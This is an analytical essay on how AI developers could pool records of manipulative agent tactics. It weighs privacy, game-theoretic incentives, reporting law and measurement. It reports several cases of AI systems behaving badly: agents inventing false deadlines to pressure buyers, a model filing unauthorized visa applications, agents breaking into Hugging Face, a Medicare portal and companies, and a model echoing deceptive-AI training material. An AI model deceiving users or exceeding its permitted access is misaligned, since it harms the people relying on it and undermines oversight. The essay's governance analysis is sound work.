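In 2020, five Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to search their combined payments for patterns that no single bank could see. They were handling 9.8 billion payments a year at the time, according to Computer Weekly. TMNL used pseudonymised data on business customers, according to Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*. It also analysed the payments of businesses that nobody suspected, whereas a bank in Singapore needs red flags before it can share a customer's details.

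A proposed Dutch law would have let banks jointly monitor all customers' transactions. In October 2022 the country's data protection authority called this "a banking dragnet", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022). In July 2024 the banks decided to wind down TMNL, their anti-money-laundering coalition, because its model was incompatible with a new EU money-laundering regulation, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024).

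Banks can still work together in a narrower form. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) argues that the new European rules leave room for information-sharing partnerships. The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, also wanted to reopen the debate, according to NL Times' *Minister wants banks to team up against money laundering, despite privacy concerns* (2025). He pointed to the €1.4 billion a year that banks spent on separate checks, and to customers who had suffered intrusive questioning, trouble making payments and even discrimination. Customers suffered these harms even though the banks were working separately.

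Slides from a Dutch compliance conference, published by riskcompliance.nl (2024), report that 90 to 95 percent of the banks' alerts were false alarms. Officials declared 8 percent of the reports that banks sent to the authorities suspicious. If the banks reported every alert that survived their checks, 1,000 alerts would lead to only four to eight suspicious cases. The figure is low partly because Dutch law deliberately requires banks to report transactions that are merely unusual, as Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* explains. Still, a bank that closed accounts because of an alert would mostly close the wrong ones.

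### False matches and stale records

In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because the credit bureau TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It eventually removed the alert from his file, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose alerts had gone to businesses could seek damages in federal court for the false matches, even though the others' files contained the same kind of error.

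Old information can do similar damage. In 2014, HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London, saying only that the mosque fell outside its "risk appetite". The trustees later discovered that World-Check, a commercial database that banks use to screen customers, had listed the mosque under terrorism. The listing drew on the mosque's history before new trustees took over in 2005. The trustees could not challenge the listing until they knew about it. The mosque then sued, and in 2017 World-Check's owner, Thomson Reuters, apologised and paid £10,000 in damages.

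Britain has since strengthened protection for customers whose banks close their accounts, as a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025). For contracts signed from April 2026, banks generally have to give 90 days' notice and specific reasons. The rules have exceptions for suspected crime, so they may still not help someone with a mistaken fraud marker.

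### Shared hashes and Lantern

Technology platforms share warnings about files as well as people. They use perceptual hashes, which, unlike ordinary hashes, stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, supplies hashes of child abuse images. American law requires platforms to report such images to NCMEC when they find them.

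Hash lists work best when a file is illegal whatever the context. In a 2023 audit of more than half a million files on NCMEC's list, reviewers confirmed that 99.99 percent met the legal definition of child abuse material. Terrorist content is harder to judge because the same video can be propaganda in one post and evidence of a war crime in another, and manipulation tactics depend on context even more. Critics of GIFCT's terrorist-content database object that outsiders can't inspect it, so a bad entry could lead several platforms to remove lawful material with no public explanation.

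Lantern is closer to a fraud database because its signals can identify accounts. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023 to help platforms find people who sexually exploit children. Members share usernames, email addresses, web addresses and keywords. In a pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared links that Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 accounts, profiles and pages. The Tech Coalition reports that in 2024 members added about 296,000 signals and acted against about 102,000 accounts. A single signal can lead to several accounts or to none, so the ratio of these numbers is not a success rate.

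The Tech Coalition tells members to treat a signal as a clue and investigate under their own rules. Critics worry that someone flagged by mistake could still lose accounts at several companies and have to appeal to each one separately.

Such an appeal can fail even when the facts are clear. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software, which also looks for abuse images that are not on any hash list, flagged the photographs. Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported in 2022.

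### Rules for a pool of agent tactics

By default, a pool should share patterns of agent behavior and leave out people's identities. Banks share names because a fraudster turned away by one bank can apply to another. But when an agent invents deadlines, the cause is its model or its instructions, so the developer can protect every user by fixing the agent. Other developers can look for the same behavior without knowing who was in the session.

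Developers would also identify people less reliably than banks do. Banks check identity documents, but an AI account may require only an email address, and a whole office may share one account. Developers can reasonably make an exception for details that belong to an attacker, such as a payee's account or a malicious web address, and compare them through private matching. Even these details need checking, because the web address may belong to an innocent company whose website was hacked.

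**A shared warning is a reason to investigate.** Suppose a developer has a million business accounts, and the owners of 100 deliberately use agents to deceive. The developer flags 80 of these, but it also flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, or about 100 accounts. Only 44 percent of the flagged accounts belong to deceivers. If every other developer closed the flagged businesses' accounts without checking, about 100 innocent businesses could lose access to all the leading agents. If a recipient's own review confirmed 72 of the 80 deceivers and cleared 90 of the 100 innocent businesses, 88 percent of the accounts still flagged would belong to deceivers.

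The review helps only if the recipient uses its own evidence, since rereading the first developer's record would tend to repeat the mistake. If a second developer files a record only because it read the first developer's, a third may think two companies found the tactic independently. Each contributor should therefore state whether it found the tactic in its own traffic, in a test or through another member.

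Tactic records should expire quickly because developers replace their models within months. A record could expire after six months unless a member reproduces the tactic on a current model. A listed web address should expire within weeks, since the site's owner may have removed the hidden instructions. The host can keep expired records for research, but members should stop using them to flag sessions or restrict agents.

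**Corrections have to reach every recipient.** A central database such as Cifas can correct a marker for all its members at once, but a pool that sends out copies needs a log of who received each record. The host can then send those recipients a correction and ask them to confirm that they have updated their detectors and lifted any restrictions based on the record. If the host deletes contributors' names, it can give each contributor a random receipt number for withdrawing a record. A developer can't easily remove a record's influence from a trained model, so it should independently confirm the tactic before training on the record.

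**Users need notice and an appeal.** When an agent has deceived a user, the developer can tell them what happened without the risk banks fear, which is tipping off a criminal. If the developer suspects the user, it could delay notice for a short fixed period, with a senior reviewer's approval, and then give its reasons. Appeals should go to someone who did not make the decision and has the power to reverse it. If the appeal succeeds, the host should tell every member that received the warning.

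European law gives the host another reason not to rate people. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A host that gave accounts risk scores could therefore fall under the GDPR's limits on such decisions, even if it left the final decision to developers.

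### The clinic's case when the agent is at fault

Suppose a rival developer receives the repaired description of the clinic's case. It runs its own agent on the bakery session 100 times, and the agent invents a deadline in 12 of those runs. The developer adds a detector that compares stated deadlines with tool results. Until the agent is fixed, the developer delays any payment that follows a deadline with no source and tells the user why. The clinic's developer tells the manager that the quotation had no expiry date, and neither developer needs to take action against anyone's account.

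A careless record could still harm the supplier. If the entry read "false expiry time on an X-ray supplier's quotation" and a member worked out which supplier it was, that member might block the company, although its quotation was honest. The manager's bank could make a similar mistake, because it saw her cancel a payment to a new payee the next morning, which might look like an escape from a scam. If the bank filed a fraud marker against the supplier, the supplier might find out only when a lender refused it credit. The record should therefore state that the agent made up the deadline and that the quotation contained none.

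### The same case when a user set up the deception

Suppose the supplier's sales manager had told the supplier's sales agent to give every hesitant buyer a false deadline of six o'clock. The purchasing agent passes the deadline on in good faith. Its developer finds the sales agent's message in the trace and clears the purchasing agent. The manager's instruction to lie is in the logs of the sales agent's developer.

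Before closing the supplier's account over the instruction, that developer should check who logged in and whether buyers who waited until the next day paid the same price, and ask the supplier to explain. The supplier's prices may really change every evening, or an outsider may have altered the agent's instructions, as happened in *Agents of Chaos*.

If the supplier has no good explanation, the developer can remove the instruction and warn the supplier. If it happens again, the developer can stop the agent from contacting buyers. The developer should close the account only for serious or repeated deception, and the supplier should be able to appeal.

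Developers only need to share the pattern, in which a supplier tells its sales agent to state a false deadline. Without the supplier's name, other developers can't stop it from switching to one of their agents and doing the same thing. But if they shared the name and all refused to serve the supplier, they would risk punishing it for a mistake and breaking competition law. A complaint to a consumer protection authority would be a better way to deal with a dishonest supplier, since the authority can investigate and hear the supplier's side.

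An organised scam that empties buyers' bank accounts might justify an exception modelled on COSMIC. A developer that found strong signs of the scam in its own traffic could ask another developer about a particular account, and the second developer could answer only if its evidence met a higher threshold. A Singapore statute permits banks to make such exchanges and sets limits on them. AI developers would need a comparable legal basis before sharing names.

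## Giving rivals a reason to contribute

Each developer gains more by reading its rivals' records than by filing its own. Suppose the developer of the clinic's purchasing agent is deciding whether to report the invented deadline to a pool. The record would show that the agent invented a deadline in 31 of 100 reruns with a hesitant user, so the developer would be admitting that its product deceives customers. A customer's lawyer could ask a court for a copy, a regulator could cite it as evidence of a deceptive practice, and a journalist could quote it. Rivals could also fix the same fault in their own agents without paying for the reviewers who found it. If the developer files nothing, it avoids all of this and can still read what the others file.

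Better records carry more legal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. The details that help others prevent the next failure also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case.

In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The next day the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, publicly condemned "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026).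 The rebuke may have been fair, but other developers could see that it came after Anthropic reported the incident itself.

### A game between two developers

A simple game shows when developers can keep sharing despite these pressures. In each round, two developers each have one record to share or withhold. Sharing leaves the giver worse off by 2 arbitrary units and the rival better off by 5.

| | B shares | B withholds |
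|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | Both gain 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is 2 better off withholding, and the same is true for B. If they play only once, neither shares, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared.

Repeated play can change this. Let d be the value of the next round as a fraction of the present one. It is low if a developer cares mainly about this quarter's results or expects the pool to close soon. Suppose a developer that withholds gets its 5 once, and its rival then cuts it off for good. A developer that always shares earns 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3 / (1 − d). Sharing is at least as good as withholding if

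3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5, which means d ≥ 0.4.

If the rival takes four rounds to notice, the withholder collects 5 four times before losing access. The condition becomes

3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 × (1 − d⁴) / (1 − d), which means d⁴ ≥ 0.4, or d ≥ about 0.8.

Members of a pool of manipulation tactics will probably be slow to detect a developer that hides its cases, because it looks just like one whose agents behave well. If rounds are quarterly and detection takes four of them, the developer could go unnoticed for a year.

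The d needed for sharing also depends on the cost of sharing. If a lawsuit based on a shared record raised that cost from 2 to 4, d would have to be at least 0.8 with immediate detection and about 0.95 with the four-round delay. If legal protection cut the cost to 1, the minimums would be 0.2 and 0.67.

The game assumes that the two developers' records are equally valuable. If a large developer instead gets records worth only 1 from a small rival, it loses 1 in every round even when both share, so sharing isn't worthwhile however much it values future rounds. A larger pool could help, because a developer cut off from it would lose the records of five rivals, say, instead of one. But each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a member that withholds records is harder to notice in a group of six than in a pair.

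### Economic models of security sharing

Economists studied the same problem when the US government began encouraging Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled firms that choose how much to spend on security and can share some of their findings. Sharing lets each firm reach its previous level of security for less money, so each spends less and, under certain conditions, still ends up more secure. But each firm does even better if it withholds its own findings while using the other's, so the arrangement needs some further incentive to last.

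Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition for customers. In their model, two firms with rival products choose their prices, their security spending and how much information to share. Sharing and security spending reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the products are close substitutes and the firms are large. This is encouraging for AI developers, who are large and sell similar agents. However, part of the gain in the model comes from weaker price competition, which antitrust authorities would not welcome.

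The more hopeful result depends on customers rewarding better security. Buyers can favor purchasing agents that don't invent deadlines only if they know which ones do. Both models also concern firms that lose money when attackers get in. An invented deadline costs the user money, while the agent may look efficient because it completes more orders. The incentive to share is therefore probably weaker for manipulation by agents than in either model.

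### Who contributes in practice

America's Automated Indicator Sharing programme shows that few organisations may contribute even when joining is easy. CISA set it up in 2016 so that companies and agencies could exchange signs of cyberattacks automatically. Participation is free and voluntary, and the 2015 act gives participants legal protection. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives the programme's figures.

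| Year | Participants | Indicators and defences shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private security platform that joined in March. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the programme would have shared fewer than 2.3 million items that year. Sharing had collapsed in 2022 because one federal body that had supplied about nine million items stopped taking part.

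These figures fit the prediction that most members will take more than they give, but they don't prove it. DHS OIG also blames CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. Only ten of the 135 participants that investigators asked for their views replied. All ten were private organisations, and those interviewed found the programme useful, but people who have given up on a programme are unlikely to answer questions about it. The figures do show that legal protection and free membership were not enough to keep contributions steady.

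Two studies of security information sharing suggest that a pool should also send each contributor something useful soon after it files a record, such as the number of rivals that reproduced the tactic. The European cybersecurity agency ENISA (2010) questioned practitioners for *Incentives and Challenges for Information Sharing in the Context of Network and Information Security*. The practitioners put most weight on saving money and receiving useful information, and named poor-quality information and damage to reputation among the main barriers. In *To Share or Not to Share*, Mermoud and colleagues (2019) surveyed 262 members of an information sharing and analysis center and found that those who expected something in return tended to share more. The survey can't show whether the expectation came first, since members who share a lot may also receive more and so come to expect it.

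### Why developers shared evidence of model copying

AI rivals have shared evidence readily when each had its own losses to prevent. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The copying method, distillation, trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. This threatens the companies' business because the resulting models are often cheaper than the originals or free to run, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

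The incentives for reporting copying differ from those in the game. A developer that reports copying presents itself as the victim, so it admits little fault. It also gains when a rival blocks the copier, because the copier then has less material for a competing product. If the developer loses 1 point by sharing but avoids losing 2, it gains even in a single round, without any threat to cut anyone off.

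When a developer reports that its own agent invents deadlines, it takes the blame and gets no direct benefit from its rivals' repairs. Members of a voluntary pool are therefore likely to withhold evidence about their own agents, both from the pool and from publication. The incentive to report attacks on agents is mixed. If a rival blocks a web page that hijacks agents, the attacker may give up, but may also concentrate on the developer that sent the warning.

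### What the law requires developers to report

A legal duty to report could push developers to contribute, since a developer that must tell an authority about a case has less reason to hide it from a pool. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the state and European rules, none of which clearly covers the clinic's case.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Would the invented deadline count? |
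|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Not as a near miss; perhaps if serious harm followed |
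| White House demand of October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Unclear, because the demand doesn't define an incident |

SB 53 mentions only deception of the developer. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the law's only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The model must also have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An agent that lies to a clinic manager about an X-ray machine falls far below that threshold.

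The European definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If false deadlines pushed someone into ruinous purchases, a developer might have to report the incident. The AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, so a detailed tactic record could help a regulator prove a violation. That gives a developer's lawyers another reason not to share it.

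These rules also tend to miss harm that builds up from many small cases. Gomez and colleagues assessed ten incidents against criteria for deciding which deserve international attention. Some psychological harm and deepfake cases became serious enough to escalate only when the criteria grouped related events. SB 53 covers single incidents, and the EU's act has no working procedure for detecting patterns. If a thousand users each lost £50 to an invented deadline, their losses could go unreported under both laws.

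The White House demand is broader but vaguer. The task force told companies that notification was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it specified no penalties or means of enforcement. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting less than a week later, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage reports. That account comes from one unnamed official, quoted by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). A developer could hardly rely on this protection until an agency put it in writing.

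Voluntary federal guidance from October comes closer to describing the clinic's case. According to Hoefer, it uses "control incident" to mean a significant action that an agent takes without being instructed to, and that breaks its operator's limits on the task or weakens human oversight. The invented deadline arguably qualifies, because it turned the manager's approval into a formality. But the guidance concerns training and evaluation rather than ordinary use, and it excludes actions that an outside attacker directs.

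### Voluntary or mandatory near-miss reports

Reporting duties can also discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report, companies will "rationally limit what they share". A shared record can reveal when the developer knew about a fault, and under SB 53 the reporting deadline runs from discovery. Some developers that receive a warning may also avoid testing their own agents, because they could find something they have to report.

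Reporting an incident can bring a developer scrutiny even when the law may not require the report. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, although it was unclear whether the AI Act required it to do so. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

GovAI's brief and the Forum take opposite positions on near misses. The brief, published in September 2026, recommends mandatory near-miss reports and independent investigations of serious cases. It also recommends testing a safe harbor to encourage early, candid reports, and making sure lessons reach the whole industry. Its main example is the Hugging Face intrusion. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, and EU rules did not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

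Recent delays in disclosure support GovAI's doubts about relying on goodwill. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If companies are this slow to disclose break-ins, they are unlikely to volunteer cases of sales pressure that nobody outside the company has noticed.

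The Forum's worry about volume is harder to answer than the fear of punishment, which a safe harbor would reduce. A duty to report every false deadline that a user ignored would overwhelm the authority with trivial cases. Gomez and colleagues propose a better trigger for continuing harms, modelled on how financial firms monitor fraud losses. The developer would track how often a harm occurs and report an abnormal change. If its agents invented deadlines in 1 session in 100,000 and the rate rose to 5 in 100,000 after a model update, the developer would report the increase instead of each case.

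Whichever approach legislators choose, they could specify that filing a record with the pool neither creates a duty to report to the authority nor fulfills one. A developer would then owe the authority the same report whether or not it had warned its rivals.

### Whether staff can talk to outsiders

If a company agrees to contribute, its engineers still have to write the records and answer rivals' questions. They will hesitate if they could be fired for a careless answer.

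Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher after the researcher talks to an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researcher says talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

Outsiders might be unable to tell who is right. Either way, other employees may become more cautious, because the dispute is over what a safety researcher was allowed to tell an evaluator. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues responsible for handling the problem. That protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, and it wouldn't cover reports to a pool's host either.

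Members could remove much of the doubt by naming the employees who may speak to the host and listing what they may discuss without further approval. Each member could also promise not to punish an employee for a good-faith answer within those limits. Staff would still need a separate way to report that their employer is hiding cases from the pool, since the company would be unlikely to approve that conversation.

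### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to make access depend on contributions, as in the game. It needs no legislation, but it can harm users, because a developer that loses access can't protect them from tactics the others already know about. The host should keep sending urgent warnings to everyone and withhold only the benefits that matter less for immediate safety, such as detailed triggers and test sessions. It should not reward members for the number of records they file, because developers could pad their contributions with trivial cases, and the swings in the American programme show how easily one supplier can dominate a total. Regular counts for the agreed tactics, including zeros, would be a better condition for access.

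*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers make an upfront payment and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. In the game, withholding saves a developer 2 in each round. If the host detects one in four cases of withholding, the developer must lose at least 8 per detected case for its average loss to match that saving. The payment could work even for a large developer that gains little from its rivals' records, but that developer would first have to agree to make it.

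Anonymous submission makes sharing less risky, but rivals in a small pool can often guess who filed a record. Anonymity also conflicts with rewarding contributors, unless only the host knows who they are. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats anonymity and enforcement as separate design choices, so a pool could require contributions and still hide their source from rivals.

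Limits on the use of records in court would address the fear of lawsuits more directly. American aviation and medicine offer two models. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA, but not if the case involves a crime or an accident. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but patients can still obtain their original medical records. A law for AI pools could likewise protect the tactic record and leave the trace available to a court. The clinic's manager could still prove that the agent had lied to her, but her lawyer couldn't use the warning the developer sent its rivals as evidence against the developer.

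Insurers and large customers could make contributing profitable. A hospital group could buy agents only from developers that report to the pool, or an insurer could charge those developers lower premiums. If the extra business is worth more than 2 a round, sharing is profitable even without the threat of exclusion. But an insurer that raised a developer's premium after reading its records would remove this incentive. Buyers and insurers should therefore ask for proof that a developer takes part, not for its records.

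Only a legal duty to report would reach developers who would rather not take part. However, it is the slowest remedy to change, and companies may report only what the wording requires. Legislators could require only a quarterly rate for each tactic on an agreed list, keep the sharing of full records voluntary, and protect those records from use in lawsuits. The clinic's developer would then have much less to gain by hiding its record, because the authority would already know how often its agents invent deadlines.

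## Testing whether the pool works and spotting its failures

If rivals do contribute, they still need to know whether the pool protects anyone. The number of records shared doesn't measure this. If six developers shared 30 tactic records in a year, the total would be the same whether every member had fixed its agents or none had opened the files.

The number of records is easy to count but is weak evidence of their quality. America's Automated Indicator Sharing programme reported more participants in 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG (2022) found only limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Large totals may also include duplicates. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected ten million items from public sources and found that 38 percent were duplicates within a single source.

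A member could raise its record count by filing the invented-deadline tactic once each for quotations, flights and hotel rooms. A successful pool might also receive fewer records each year, because agents would have stopped using the tactics.

### What to measure instead

The time from a tactic's first appearance to a warning is more informative. The clock should start with the earliest session that contains the tactic, even if reviewers find that session later. Suppose the clinic's session took place on March 12, a reviewer confirmed the tactic on April 9, the host sent a warning on April 14, and a rival switched on a detector on April 30. The warning came after 33 days and the rival's detector after 49. Finding and confirming the tactic took 28 of the 33 days, so a faster host would have saved at most five. The developer can report these intervals without the dates.

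An average over the warnings sent will look too good, because it leaves out cases that members have noticed but not yet reported. The host should also ask how old each member's unconfirmed cases are.

An early warning may contain too little information to be useful. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tracked what 16 providers published on six serious software flaws. For a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, the first addresses of attacking machines came out 30 days after the flaw became public and made up 44 percent of the eventual list. Five days later, the list was 98 percent complete. A pool should therefore note when a record first contained enough information for another developer to run a test.

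Recipients also have to act on the records they receive. Suppose the host sends each of the 30 records to the five other members, making 150 deliveries. If 45 deliveries lead to a new detector, a repair or a restriction, 30 percent of deliveries led to a change. If those changes came from 24 of the records, 80 percent of the records led at least one member to make a change. The host should publish both percentages and check a sample of the claimed changes, since a member could count a trivial edit.

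Counting the tactics that two or more members have seen shows which problems are common. The count should include only cases that a member found before reading another member's record.

To measure false alarms, the host needs harmless cases as well as real ones. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 confirmed cyberattacks with 12 software flaws and advisories that led to no publicly reported harm. The US national vulnerability database had entries for 11 of the 12, as expected of a general catalogue. Government alerts covered none of them, but with only 12 cases, their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22 percent.

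The last measure is how often outsiders identify a user from a released record. The host should publish the number of attempts, the number of successes, and the hours spent. If a team fails on all 60 records it tries, the true success rate could still be about 5 percent.

### What studies of security feeds have found

Security companies have sold and exchanged warnings for years, so researchers have been able to compare different feeds. Most feeds list indicators, such as the internet addresses of attacking machines or the hashes of malicious files.

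In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file hashes over almost eight months. They sorted the address feeds into six categories of threat. In four categories, more than 97 percent of the addresses appeared in only one feed. In the other two, the share was 88 percent for machines that guess passwords and 73 percent for machines that scan the internet for weaknesses. Data from the same feeds two years earlier showed a similar pattern.

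Expensive feeds overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, an average of only 2.5 to 4.0 percent of indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average.

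More recently, *TIBlender* (2026) reported similar results for a system that gathers indicators from social media. Over 31 days, each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 percent of the system's indicators. Of the 1,126 indicators that also appeared in those feeds, the system found only 18.7 percent first, so a new source can add a lot without being faster.

Low overlap supports pooling, because each source holds much that the others lack, but it also suggests that the combined list is far from complete. Li and colleagues checked the scanning feeds against records of machines that had probed a large block of unused internet addresses. All the feeds together contained less than 2 percent of those 20.7 million machines. Some entries are also unique because they are wrong. One feed listed an address belonging to the software site GitHub, so a company that blocked every entry would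 have cut off the site.

Manipulation tactics probably overlap more than indicators such as internet addresses do. An attacker can change an address in minutes, but a way of working lasts longer and other attackers can copy it. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) found that only 34 percent of the 152 groups in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, had a technique that no other group used. The figure rose to 39 percent after a program searched the underlying reports for more techniques. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) found that combining several reports on the same attack campaign let software identify about 26 percent more of its techniques. For most methods, the gains levelled off after 10 to 15 reports.

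Coverage also looks better when researchers count attacks instead of indicators. In the study by Emeksiz and colleagues, security vendors' research and US government alerts together covered 50 of the 54 attacks. That figure overstates coverage, because the study included only attacks that had left some public sign by the day they happened.

If manipulation tactics follow this pattern, a pool's list of tactics would grow quickly at first and then more slowly, even as new members joined. Later members would still contribute counts, triggers and defences.

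### Estimating what the pool misses

Developers can estimate how many tactics exist by applying a method called capture–recapture to their lists of tactics. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one developer records 40 tactics, another records 50, and 10 are on both lists. The first developer has found 10 of the second's 50, or 20 percent. If it has found 20 percent of all tactics, its 40 are a fifth of the total:

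40 × 50 / 10 = 200.

Together the developers have seen 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 tactics, which leaves an estimated 120 that neither has seen. The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten matches. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 110 to 270 for the total number of tactics, seen and unseen, and even that assumes the two developers find tactics independently.

Similar detectors break this assumption. Suppose there are 200 tactics, but both developers' detectors can recognise only the 60 most obvious. If one developer listed 40 tactics and the other listed 50, about 33 would appear on both lists, and the formula would give a total of about 60. Together the developers would have seen about 57, so they would think they had found almost everything, even though neither could detect the other 140.

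Copying has the same effect. Li and colleagues found that 93 percent of one password-guessing feed also appeared in another, and they could not tell whether either feed had copied the other. Members of a pool read one another's records, so their lists will become more alike even if their detectors differ.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If reviewers gave five of the ten shared tactics different names, the developers would find only five matches and estimate 400 tactics. Such mismatches are common in security data. Jin and colleagues found that 60 percent of malware family names matched no entry in their reference lists, mostly because producers used their own naming conventions. Detectors that specialise in different tactics also reduce the overlap and so raise the estimate.

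A third list, compiled by other means, can expose a bad estimate. Suppose the developers with 57 tactics collect 30 tactics from user complaints and find only six of them on their own lists. They would then know that their lists were far from complete. An outside team could also measure the blind spot directly by hiding known tactics in test sessions and counting how many each detector catches.

### Planted records and leaks

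A rival could file a false record to make other developers restrict a useful feature. Something similar may have happened among antivirus companies. In 2015 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed former employees, that Kaspersky Lab had altered harmless files to trick rivals' programs into treating them as malicious. Kaspersky denied it, but in 2010 it had openly demonstrated how easily such a trick could work by labelling ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous, according to Reuters.

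Two warning signs in a pool would be a tactic that only its contributor can reproduce and several confirmations with the same wording. The host should try to reproduce each tactic on an invented session before recommending any restriction. It should also keep the contributor's name until it succeeds, so it can trace a false record.

An accurate record can still do harm if it leaks. Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its software before it publishes the fixes. In March 2012, code for attacking a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared online within days of the fix. Microsoft found that one of these companies, Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled it from the programme.

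A leak from the pool might show up as a sudden rise in the use of a tactic soon after a warning about it, or as an attack that reuses the wording of a record. The host can make leaks traceable by giving each member a slightly different version of an invented session. For example, a bakery might buy an oven in one member's copy and a mixer in another's. The triggers should go only to members that need them for testing.

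### Records that train a model in the tactic

Text that describes deception can influence a model trained on it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an early version of the model that repeated details from fictional scenarios about a deceptive AI. The scenarios came from an earlier study whose published transcripts were in the training data.

Although no pool was involved, a pool's invented sessions would be similar material, since they show an agent deceiving a user. A developer should suspect contamination if a new model mentions the bakery unprompted, or invents deadlines more often than the previous model when both are tested on sessions neither has seen. Members should store records away from general training data and put a unique string of characters in each one, so that filters can find stray copies. A developer that deliberately trains on a record to make its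 agent more honest should run the same test before and after training.

### Warnings that nobody reads

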